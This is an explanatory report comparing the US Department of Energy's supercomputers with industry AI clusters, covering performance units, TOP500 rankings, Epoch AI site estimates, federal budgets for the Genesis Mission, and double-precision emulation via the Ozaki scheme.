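# Can the US Department of Energy's supercomputers keep pace with industry's AI clusters?

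## The machines on each side and the size of the gap

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories and the largest public supercomputers in the United States. Two of its offices buy most of those machines. Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) pays for the ones that outside scientists can apply to use. These are at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Argonne and Oak Ridge each house a "leadership computing facility", a center that runs a very large open machine and gives large blocks of computing time to a limited number of projects. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, owns El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. El Capitan simulates weapons that the United States no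 longer explodes in tests.

Companies instead build AI clusters, single sites where many AI chips, now often hundreds of thousands, share a network to train or run large AI models. As recently as 2019, the most powerful AI supercomputer on record was a DOE machine, Summit at Oak Ridge. By November 2026, the largest company sites each had more than twenty times El Capitan's capacity for AI work. That multiple depends heavily on the unit used to measure capacity, and the units in press releases are nearly useless for comparing these machines.

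### Exaflops of what?

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and fewer bits mean coarser rounding. Most physical simulation uses 64-bit numbers, known as double precision or FP64, which carry about 16 significant decimal digits. A simulation may take millions of steps, each starting from the previous result, so coarse rounding could build up errors until the answer was meaningless. Training an AI model tolerates much coarser rounding because it repeatedly adjusts billions of parameters, and small errors mostly cancel out. Developers therefore use low precision, meaning 16 bits or fewer. Circuits for shorter numbers take up less space, so more of them fit on a chip. On recent AI chips, each halving of the number of bits roughly doubles the speed.

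Engineers measure that speed in arithmetic operations per second. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second and an exaflop is 10^18. The TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, orders them twice a year by their score on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test in which the machine solves a very large system of linear equations in double precision. The score is the speed the machine sustained during the test rather than a figure from its specification sheet.

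Even a single machine's score can vary nearly a thousandfold depending on the benchmark. El Capitan reaches 1.809 exaflops on HPL but only 17.41 petaflops, about 1% as much, on HPCG, which is closer to the memory-heavy work of many real simulations (TOP500, *HPCG*, 2025). On HPL-MxP, which does most of the arithmetic in low precision and then refines the answer, it reaches 16.7 exaflops, according to the Russian trade publication Открытые системы (*Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500*, 2026).

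Vendors' "AI exaflops" inflate the comparison further. Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle are building two machines for DOE at Argonne, called Solstice and Equinox, with 110,000 Nvidia chips between them. DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer* reports a vendor figure of 2,200 exaflops of AI performance for the pair. That figure is not comparable with El Capitan's 1.809 exaflops, though it is about 1,200 times larger, because it is a theoretical peak in low precision and El Capitan's is a measured result in double precision.

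A fairer unit is the H100 equivalent (H100e), the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, which was the standard AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, divides each chip's maximum speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Epoch excludes the speed gain from "sparsity", a feature that lets a chip skip zeros arranged in a set pattern. The speeds on specification sheets often include the skipped operations, which doubles the figure.

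The advertised 2,200 exaflops, spread over 110,000 chips, comes to 20 petaflops per chip. Epoch's counts for Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation work out at about 2.5 H100e per chip, or 5 petaflops, a quarter of the advertised figure. Counting 4-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit would double the 5 petaflops, and counting sparsity would double it again, which would explain the whole difference. Measured in H100e, the two Argonne machines together come to nearly 280,000, about six times El Capitan's total of about 44,000.

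H100e also measures peak performance, which no machine sustains all day. It doesn't account for memory, the network between chips or how well the software runs. It also doesn't measure double-precision performance, so it would be a poor guide for someone buying a machine to model fusion plasmas.

### What the TOP500 leaves out

By TOP500 ranking, DOE still appears competitive. In the November 2026 edition, El Capitan is second in the world, Frontier at Oak Ridge is third and Aurora at Argonne is fourth. The United States has 163 systems on the list and China has 18, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

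LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, ranks first with 2.198 exaflops. It entered the list in June more than 20% ahead of El Capitan and is the first machine in China to lead since 2017, according to TOP500 (2026). It runs on custom 304-core processors. LineShine also leads on the memory-heavy benchmark, with 22 petaflops, while El Capitan still leads on the low-precision one. Which country ranks first can therefore depend on the type of arithmetic tested.

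Little else changed. TOP500's summary of the November edition (2026) reported an unchanged top ten and just 27 new systems, the fewest ever by a wide margin. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* [The most boring TOP500 in history, but with a small Chinese surprise] (2026) interprets the low turnover as a sign of a mature market. That may be right for double-precision supercomputers, but in the same months Epoch recorded company sites adding tens or hundreds of thousands of H100e at a time.

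Almost none of that construction appears on the list, because entry is voluntary and the owner has to run the test and submit the result. Chinese institutions, for example, largely stopped entering their most capable systems around 2023, according to TechSpot (2026), and LineShine was unknown to the public until it debuted at number one. To enter, a cloud provider would have to take a large block of chips away from paying work, run a double-precision test that the chips weren't bought for, and reveal something about its capacity to competitors. Some companies still enter, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists Microsoft's Eagle seventh. But the clusters where companies train their leading models are mostly absent, so DOE's second, third and fourth places rank its machines only against others whose owners chose to enter.

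### How industry overtook the public sector

To get round this problem, researchers have had to assemble their own lists. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025, found through company announcements, news reports, TOP500 entries and records of notable AI models. Each system had chips suited to AI and at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time it started up. The paper bases its growth rates on the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten by peak speed on 16-bit numbers when they started up.

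The performance of these leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling about every nine months. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of roughly 1.6 a year. Summit led in 2019 with 27,648 Nvidia chips. The leader in March 2025 was Colossus, in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company (then xAI, now SpaceXAI). It had 200,000 chips, about 300 megawatts of power and an estimated $7 billion of hardware, and it was more than 50 times as fast as Summit.

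Ownership changed just as quickly, with companies' share of the computing capacity in the dataset rising from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7 times a year, and that of the leading public systems 1.9 times. Epoch AI's growth rates for total installed capacity are almost the same, at 2.7 times a year for the private sector and 1.8 for the public sector. Public capacity grew fast, but at those rates the ratio of private to public capacity rises by half every year and doubles in about 20 months.

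In March 2025, a few months after DOE's El Capitan reached the top of the TOP500 list, it had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though they believe the overall distribution is broadly representative. Most of the missing capacity is probably corporate, because public laboratories announce their machines, while Google, for example, hardly publicizes where it deploys its own AI chips. If so, the 80% estimate for the private share is too low.

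### The single-site record in 2026

Epoch now tracks individual data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements. Since Colossus opened in the summer of 2024, the record for the largest single site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. The trend rests on about ten record-holders, so Epoch reran the calculation 1,000 times with random errors added to the data. Most results fell between factors of 2.3 and 5.1 a year, which correspond to doubling times of roughly ten and five months. Epoch expects its capacity estimate for each record-holding site to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time, and its date to be within three months.

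Sites passed one million H100 equivalents (H100e) in the second half of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) put Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, at 1,019,000 H100e on November 1, with a capital cost of $31.2 billion. The same log put New Carlisle, the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic, at 818,000 two weeks earlier. Epoch had projected that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second site in Memphis, would reach 1.1 million by July.

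The order changes when the sites are ranked by power capacity. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), New Carlisle comes first with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 and Stargate Abilene with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, though a data center may not always use its full capacity. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of these three sites is uncertain. Abilene leads New Carlisle in computing because its chips deliver about 50% more computing per watt, by Epoch's figures.

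The largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster, because an owner can split a site among many jobs or customers. Epoch's dataset also covered only about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026 (5.2 million of some 20 million H100e). Epoch looked for the biggest sites first, so its figure for the largest site should be more reliable than any total from the dataset.

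### DOE's machines, running and planned

DOE has also been buying supercomputers, and the ones it buys now are designed with AI in mind. The table shows the status of each at the start of December 2026.

| Machine | Laboratory | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore (NNSA) | AMD MI300A | Running since 2024; 1.809 exaflops on HPL |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | AMD MI250X | Running since 2022; 1.353 exaflops |
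| Aurora | Argonne | Intel GPU Max | Running, at full scale since 2024; 1.012 exaflops |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X | Live since November 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Due in 2026; arrival unconfirmed |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | No public date |
| Doudna | Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Originally due in 2026; mid-2027 is a later, unconfirmed date |
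| Mission | Los Alamos (NNSA) | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Planned for late 2027 |
| Vision | Los Alamos (NNSA) | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Planned; no firm date |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | Planned for 2028 |

*AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) describes Lux, the newest arrival, as the first machine of the Genesis Mission, the DOE-led federal programme launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Lux is also the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and DOE; the second is Discovery. The deal is worth about a thirtieth of what Epoch thinks Stargate Abilene cost. Lux entered the TOP500 at number 14, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). The South Korean machine at number 12 scored 342.6 petaflops, according to ServerNews, so Lux's double-precision score must be less than a fifth of El Capitan's.

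The schedule for the Argonne pair is much less clear. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* said that work on Equinox would start immediately and that the machine would be delivered in 2026. DBTA reported that it would be available in the first half of the year. The year is nearly over, and its arrival is still unconfirmed. DOE's announcement gave no operating date for Solstice, by far the larger of the two, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) pointed out at the time. The plan also included three other Argonne machines, Minerva, Janus and Tara. The five Argonne machines, together with Mission and Vision at Los Alamos in New Mexico, are the seven new AI supercomputers that NVIDIA counts in its partnership with DOE.

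In July, NNSA (2026) said Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build Mission and Vision on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, the generation after Blackwell. Dell is to supply Doudna, which will use Nvidia chips suited to both AI and simulation. The Star's *US Energy Department unveils supercomputer that merges with AI* (2025) treated DOE's choice of Dell in May 2025 as a sign that two kinds of computing that were once separate were merging.

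According to *2.688 NVIDIA çipiyle güçlendirilen süper bilgisayar, bilimsel keşifleri hızlandıracak*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, another American machine came into service late in 2026. It has 2,688 Nvidia chips, and the plan is to let AI agents run scientific experiments on their own. The machine's name and owner are unclear. It hardly affects the size of the gap, because even if every chip were a top Blackwell model, the total would be below 7,000 H100e.

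Solstice is the machine that could change the comparison. When Stargate Abilene added 100,800 of Nvidia's B300 chips in late October, Epoch AI raised its estimate for the site by 255,000 H100e. The B300 is a Blackwell chip, and at the same rate Solstice's 100,000 Blackwell chips should come to about 250,000 H100e. But DOE has specified only "Blackwell", and that family includes slower chips. An older Epoch entry, for a planned Oracle cluster of B200 chips, implies about 2.3 H100e per chip, which would bring Solstice down to 230,000.

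El Capitan's figure of 44,000 H100e is 22% of Colossus's 200,000 chips, which were as fast as the H100. The 22% was calculated for 16-bit arithmetic, while H100e uses 8-bit, but the ratio is the same because El Capitan's chips and the H100 both run twice as fast in 8-bit. The next table compares both DOE machines with the largest company site at several dates, as if Solstice had been running all along.

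| Date | Company site | H100e | El Capitan's size relative to it | Solstice's size relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 22% | 125% |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 15% | 83% |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 12% | 68% |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 9% | 53% |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 6% | 33% |
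| November 2026 | Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 4% | 25% |

In the first half of 2025, Solstice would have been at or near the record size. By that October, when DOE announced it, it would have been two thirds the size of the largest site, and a year later about a quarter. Given Epoch's margin of error on Abilene, that last figure could be anywhere from 19% to 32%. Equinox, at about 25,000 H100e, is smaller than El Capitan and very small compared with the largest sites.

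How Solstice compares with the largest industry site will depend mostly on when it opens, and DOE has not given a date. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so if Solstice opened before then, it would still have about a quarter of the largest site's capacity. For the start of 2028, Epoch projects 3.7 million H100e at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, and Solstice would be 7% of that. Such projections are uncertain. On October 30 Epoch cut its estimate for another very large site, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.25 million. Solstice would be 11% of the smaller figure.

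## The case for much more federal AI computing

Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and the director of the Genesis Mission, thinks the public sector has far too little AI computing. "We don't have enough AI compute," he said of the federal government and universities at an industry symposium in March 2026, according to MeriTalk. In June he called for "a new generation of AI supercomputers" to complement DOE's simulation machines, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). He also wants leading AI models built for science, and AI agents that link the laboratories' supercomputers with future quantum computers.

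The queues for DOE's machines suggest that he is right about some kind of shortage. Every year scientists ask the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), at the Berkeley laboratory, for 3 to 10 times as much computing time as it can provide, according to *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, the ASCR budget request for fiscal 2027. In the 2025 round of INCITE, a competition for time on the Argonne and Oak Ridge machines, applicants asked for three times the supply, and in a second competition, for work that matters to DOE's own missions, they asked for five times the supply. But scientists don't pay for the time they win, so they have every reason to ask for plenty. The figures also don't separate AI from simulation, so although DOE could clearly fill more machines, they are a poor guide to how many of those machines should be AI clusters.

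### From a shortage to public ownership

A shortage doesn't by itself mean that the government should build. The full argument for public ownership has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some research is valuable to the public but won't earn a company enough to be worth doing.
2. Part of that research needs large AI clusters.
3. Scientists who depend on companies for those clusters risk their independence, or risk losing access halfway through a project.
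4. So the government should own the capacity.

One of the Genesis projects that DOE announced in October illustrates the first premise (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The project, led by MIT, uses AI to speed up calculations in fundamental particle physics, and it is hard to see which company would pay for that. But the line between research that companies would fund and research they wouldn't is blurry. A company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, leads another project in the same batch, a digital model of its own fusion device.

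How large the clusters need to be is the most disputed part of the argument, and a later section tests it.

Advocates concerned about dependence on companies can point to Pilz and colleagues' finding that companies' share of capacity doubled to 80% in six years. The same researchers caution that a machine's owner isn't always its user, since many companies rent theirs out through the cloud. The bigger worry may be losing access. In July Microsoft promised the Genesis Mission $60 million, of which $40 million is credit for cloud computing and AI that researchers can spend over three years. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, called the sum a drop in the bucket. After three years Microsoft can renew the credits or let them lapse, and a laboratory that has built its work around them has little say.

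Even if all three premises hold, they don't quite show that the government should own the machines, because a long contract could also guarantee access. DOE's own budget lines for the computing centers at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley include "system leases", so legal ownership can't be what matters most. DOE gives scientists a say over who uses the machines, because reviewers award time on scientific merit and no paying customer can outbid them. The better conclusion is therefore that the government should control the capacity for as long as the research needs it.

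Few advocates rely on the whole argument. Gil's case rests on the value of the research and the amount of computing it needs. He has built Genesis around companies rather than treating them as a danger to that research. They have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Some of his allies also have a commercial interest. John Roese, Dell's chief technology officer, argued at the March symposium that "the government and industry are solving the same problem", and Dell is supplying Doudna, the next machine at Berkeley.

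Supporters of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme led by the National Science Foundation (NSF) to give US researchers computing, data and models, care more about dependence on companies. The federal task force that designed NAIRR worried that AI research was becoming limited to large companies and rich universities. But it recommended a mix of providers, including commercial clouds, rather than full public ownership.

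DOE's 2024 proposal, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), came closest to making the full case for much more federal AI computing. It would have put very large AI machines in the national laboratories, partly to give the government the expertise to judge AI systems for itself.

### What advocates asked for and what they got

FASST never received the proposed funding. The Department of Energy AI Act, a Senate bill from Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. NAIRR got further, though on a small scale. Its task force asked in January 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years, and a year later NSF opened a pilot that ran partly on computing from companies and other agencies. The CREATE AI Act, which would write NAIRR into law, lapsed along with the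 FASST bill, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. The president's 2027 request would cut NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

ASCR's budget has barely changed compared with industry's spending. Congress gave it $1.036 billion for fiscal 2025 and $1.116 billion for 2026, and the administration asked for $1.104 billion for 2027. The House bill would provide $1.18 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Only part of this money buys computers. In 2026 the two leadership computing facilities received $513 million and NERSC $154 million, but those sums cover electricity, floor space, staff and user support as well as leases and new machines. The same budget lines fund Doudna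 and Discovery, the Oak Ridge machine planned for 2028, and DOE doesn't list hardware spending separately.

The largest request for AI machines is outside ASCR. For 2027 the administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which had no appropriation in 2026. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the money was for three AI supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice, and some work on quantum computing. The Department of Energy's budget request for the office, *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*, doesn't make clear how much would be spent on hardware. One passage includes acquiring supercomputers among the purposes, while in another the money is for running the new machines and improving the laboratories' infrastructure. The whole $1.2 billion is a single line assigned to DOE headquarters.

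Both chambers of Congress have turned the request down. In November, Senate appropriators proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. No final bill had passed when Wilkinson wrote on November 23, and the stopgap law that holds DOE funding at 2026 levels expires on December 11. "We are limited by funding", Gil said in Wilkinson's article. In June he told Axios (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026) that for Genesis to last, Congress must provide more money for research and pass a bipartisan law that makes the programme permanent.

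The $5 billion in the headlines is something else. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced in July that federal agencies had committed more than that to Genesis, and about 15 agencies have now joined. There seems to be no public breakdown of how much will buy computers. The awards that DOE has described pay mostly for research:

- In December 2025 it announced $320 million for AI-for-science projects, largely at national laboratories, according to Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*.
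- It then offered about $293 million to teams working on a list of national challenges, and drew more than 5,000 proposals. The first 278 winners came in July.
- The October awards gave $159 million to 12 projects, on subjects such as enzyme design, geothermal reservoirs and chips that survive radiation.

Some of these teams will presumably rent computers, but the awards do not include a new AI cluster, so the $5 billion is not the government's equivalent of the cost of an industry site.

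### The price of an industry-sized site

On October 28 Epoch AI put the capital cost of Stargate Abilene at $23.4 billion for 764,000 H100e, or about $31,000 per H100e. By November the site had cost $31.2 billion, which is 28 times ASCR's 2026 budget. If ASCR spent its whole budget on one such site, with nothing left for staff, electricity, networks or research, it would finish paying for it in the 2050s. The whole Office of Science, which also runs DOE's particle accelerators and X-ray sources, would need almost four years of its $8.25 billion annual budget.

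Abilene isn't unusually expensive. According to Epoch's figures, Amazon's New Carlisle site cost about $48,000 per H100e, and Lake Mariner, an Anthropic site that uses Google's chips, cost about $27,000. The next table applies Abilene's price to the sums above, assuming each is spent entirely on building a site.

| Sum | Amount | What became of it | H100e it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASST bill | $12 billion over five years | Lapsed in January 2025 | 390,000 |
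| Genesis commitments | More than $5 billion | Announced in July 2026; mostly unspecified | 163,000 |
| NAIRR task force plan | $2.6 billion over six years | NSF runs a much smaller version | 85,000 |
| AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | Both chambers rejected it | 39,000 |
| ASCR, 2026 | $1.1 billion | Enacted, for all purposes | 36,000 |
| Senate draft for Genesis, 2027 | $468 million | In negotiation | 15,000 |
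| Stargate Abilene | $31.2 billion | Built | 1,019,000 |

The amounts in the last column are too high, because no agency would spend everything on construction and the price leaves out electricity and staff. Even by these estimates, FASST, the most ambitious proposal, would have bought less than two fifths of today's Abilene, and only by the end of its five years. Falling chip prices would have let the money buy more, but companies benefit from them too.

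At Abilene's price, Equinox and Solstice together would cost about $8.5 billion, seven times the $1.2 billion that the administration requested for the two systems, Lux and the quantum work combined. Unless DOE is getting the chips at a very large discount, most of the capital has to come from later budgets or from the companies. The next section covers the terms of those partnerships.

The cost objection therefore rules out parity with industry, but it is much weaker against what advocates have proposed, because none of these proposals asked for a public cluster the size of Abilene. A cluster of 50,000 H100e, slightly larger than El Capitan by this measure and about 5% of Abilene, would cost $1.5 billion, or about $300 million a year if it lasted five years. That is more than a quarter of ASCR's budget, so ASCR couldn't absorb it without closing something, but Congress could provide extra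 money. The House bill would already raise the Office of Science's budget by $275 million for 2027, though for other purposes.

The harder question for advocates is how much computing the government should buy. If the aim is to match a fixed fraction of the largest company site, federal spending would have to grow with industry's. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.9 each year, and no plausible budget would keep up with that for long. Spending could stay flat or even fall as chips improve if the government aimed to support a fixed amount of research instead. Gil has not publicly tied his case to a number of chips, and appropriators have no obvious way to work one out from his stated goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade.

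### Whose money pays for Genesis

Many scientists who don't object to public AI computing fear that it will be funded by cuts to their own research. The 2027 request would cut the Office of Science's budget by 13%, to $7.14 billion. Its computing program, ASCR, would lose 1%, while basic energy sciences would lose 20% and biological and environmental research 54%. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for the office's budget, put the proposed cut to research at $890 million and asked Congress to add $420 million instead.

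These fears predate the request. When DOE created its new offices in late 2025, Cho reported concern that the department would carve them out of the Office of Science. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one longtime observer told him. In March DOE said it would merge its particle physics and nuclear physics programmes. Every physicist quoted on the point in *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (2026), Cho's article for *Science*, expected a funding squeeze to help pay for Genesis. Young-Kee Kim of the University of Chicago attributed the merger to DOE having lost too many staff to keep running both programmes.

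Their expectations don't show that money has moved, but the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, offers better evidence. According to IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, most of the first roughly $614 million in Genesis awards and offers came from DOE's regular appropriations or the laboratories' discretionary research funds, and included ongoing work that the Office of Science already funded. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* likewise treated the July commitments as a sign that the administration was steering existing science spending toward AI.

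Gil disputes this. In an interview that the American Institute of Physics published on November 20, he pushed back on reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Whether Genesis diverts funds depends largely on what counts as diverting. If a group that already had DOE money wins a Genesis award to continue the same work, the funding has a new label but nobody has lost any. If DOE starts a new AI project within a fixed budget, some other proposal goes unfunded. IFP's account is consistent with both, and distinguishing them would require comparing each programme's grants before and after Genesis.

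The charge is weaker for the supercomputers themselves. The House committee's staff said the $1.2 billion was reallocated from the Office of Science, and the proposed cut to that office, $1.11 billion, is close enough in size to suggest a link. But Zhang traced the $1.2 billion to funds that Congress had appropriated years earlier for hydrogen hubs, and the Office of Science never controlled those funds.

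The trade-off is clearer in ASCR's own request. Its computing and network facilities would keep almost all their money, while funding for applied mathematics and computer science research would fall by almost a third, from $161 million to $110 million. DOE says it is consolidating some of this work and moving some to the department-wide AI initiative. Partnerships with other sciences and work on new computing technologies would gain a combined $41 million. Mathematicians still have reason to complain, because DOE says in its own request that better methods have contributed at least as much to computational science as better hardware has.

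Congress has so far refused most of the trade. The House bill would give the Office of Science $8.53 billion, which is $1.39 billion more than the administration wanted. It would give the AI and quantum office nothing. Basic energy sciences and both physics programmes would grow slightly. Biological and environmental research would still lose $54 million, or about 6% of its budget, instead of the 54% the administration proposed.

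## The case that DOE need not match industry

Some people doubt that DOE should try to keep up with industry, even if Congress provided the money. Some think the comparison is misleading because DOE built its largest machines to simulate weapons, climate and materials, and AI clusters do a different job. Others accept that DOE needs AI computing but think it should share or rent the companies' machines.

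### What a simulation needs

A program that simulates heat spreading through a block of metal divides the block into small cells and advances in short time steps. At each step, it fetches the temperatures of each cell and its six neighbors from memory, does a few additions and multiplications, and writes the result back. Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, puts this kind of work at about half an arithmetic operation per byte moved, so the arithmetic circuits spend much of their time waiting for data. AI training, by contrast, consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, where a chip can use each number it fetches thousands of times.

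Simulations also need different things from the network than AI training does. A large simulation spreads its cells over thousands of chips, and after every step each chip needs the temperatures along its neighbors' edges before it can continue. These messages are small and frequent, so short delays add up. In AI training, the chips periodically pool their corrections to the model, which moves a lot of data at once. Simulation programs also differ more from one another than AI models do. According to *Colossus versus El Capitan*, on John D. Cook's blog, this variety is one reason DOE machines take so long to put together.

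AI clusters can have fast networks and do double-precision arithmetic. In 2024 Colossus had a 400-gigabit network connection for each of its 100,000 chips, at least twice the speed of those in DOE's three largest machines, according to ServeTheHome's *US HPC and the DOGE Impact on Next-Gen Supercomputers*. Its theoretical peak in double precision was about 6 exaflops, against 2.7 for El Capitan. xAI didn't submit an HPL score, so nobody outside the company knows how much of that peak Colossus could have sustained.

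So in 2024, anyone who bought an AI cluster also got a lot of double-precision performance. This is often not true of newer chips. The next table shows manufacturers' peak speeds, mostly taken from Matsuoka and from *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026).

| Chip | Double precision (teraflops) | 8-bit (teraflops) | Ratio | DOE machine |
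|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 60 | 1,979 | 33 | None of the largest |
| AMD MI355X | 79 | 5,000 | 64 | Lux |
| Nvidia B200 | 40 | 4,500 | 113 | Possibly Equinox and Solstice |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 17,500 | 530 | Doudna, Mission, Vision |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.3 | 5,000 | 3,800 | Possibly Equinox and Solstice |

DOE's choice of Blackwell chip therefore matters far more for simulation than for AI. With 100,000 B200s, Solstice would have a theoretical peak of 4 exaflops in double precision, well above El Capitan's. With B300s, it would have 0.13 exaflops, about a twentieth of El Capitan's. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* includes a photograph of a B200, which is at best a hint that Solstice will use that chip.

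### Rebuilding double precision from small numbers

Nvidia compensates for the loss of double-precision circuits with the Ozaki scheme, which uses a chip's fast low-precision circuits to multiply matrices to double-precision accuracy. Nvidia added the scheme to cuBLAS, its standard library for such calculations, in October 2025. The company lists 200 teraflops of emulated double-precision matrix multiplication for its Rubin chip, six times the chip's native double-precision speed.

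Suppose a chip can multiply only two-digit numbers, but can add up the results without rounding. It can still multiply 1,234 by 5,678:

1. Split each number into two slices, 12 and 34 for the first number and 56 and 78 for the other.
2. Multiply every slice of one number by every slice of the other: 12 × 56 = 672, 12 × 78 = 936, 34 × 56 = 1,904 and 34 × 78 = 2,652.
3. Shift each result to its proper place and add: 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652.

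The answer is exact. The real scheme slices every entry of two matrices and multiplies the matrices of slices. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes how it then scales the products back and adds them in double precision. The scheme can skip products too small to affect the result. In the example, leaving out 34 × 78 would change the answer by only 0.04%. Double precision takes seven or eight 8-bit slices per matrix, and so up to 64 matrix multiplications.

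A newer version, Ozaki II, needs only about 16 because it works with remainders. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of products, such as 12 × 14 + 23 × 17. The program chooses a few small divisors with no common factors, such as 9, 10 and 11. For each divisor, it replaces every number in the sum with its remainder, does the arithmetic, and takes the remainder of the result. This gives 1, 9 and 9. The only whole number below 990 (9 × 10 × 11) that leaves those three remainders is 559, which is the right answer. The chip never multiplies a number larger than 10. For real matrices, the program first scales the entries to whole numbers and then uses 15 or 16 divisors, most of them close to 255.

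Świrydowicz and colleagues tested how well this works on three recent chips. They all work for AMD, which competes with Nvidia partly on native double precision, but they published their code, and some of their results favor emulation. For example, Ozaki II gave identical results on all three chips, while native double precision did not.

Emulation is slow on small matrices because splitting and reassembling the numbers takes time. On AMD's MI355X, the most accurate version ran at a sixth of native speed for matrices with 1,024 rows, matched it at 4,096 and was twice as fast at 40,960. The gains were much larger on Nvidia's B300, up to 67 times native speed for the equivalent 8-bit version, but mainly because the chip's native speed is so low. Emulation also raised the memory needed for two matrices with 40,960 rows and their product from 37.5 gigabytes to about 120.

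Numbers of very different sizes can also cause errors. Suppose a row contains 1,234 and 0.0056, and the matching column contains 1 and 1,000,000. The correct result is 1,234 + 5,600 = 6,834. If the scheme keeps only four digits, counted from the largest number in the row or column, the 0.0056 and the 1 become zero, and so does the answer. The real scheme keeps far more digits, so only a more extreme spread would cause an error this severe. In the AMD test, accuracy began to slip at smaller spreads and the results were badly wrong once the scale factors spanned about 20 orders of magnitude, while native double precision was unaffected.

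The scheme's most serious limitation is that it only multiplies matrices. Świrydowicz and colleagues looked at eleven applications and benchmarks, including codes for hydrodynamics, particle transport and molecular dynamics, and found that large matrix multiplications were not the main work in ten of them. They conclude that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific supercomputing. That percentage is rough because it comes from a selection of test programs, not a record of what DOE's users run.

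Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN supercomputing center in Kobe, Japan, thinks emulation can do much more. He argues that programmers could recast even grid calculations like the heat example as 8-bit matrix multiplications, and keep the intermediate results on the chip so that the extra work adds little time. He concedes that a common tool, the three-dimensional Fourier transform, would still run several times slower than the memory allows. Most of his speed figures come from a model, and he has not yet published the full measurements.

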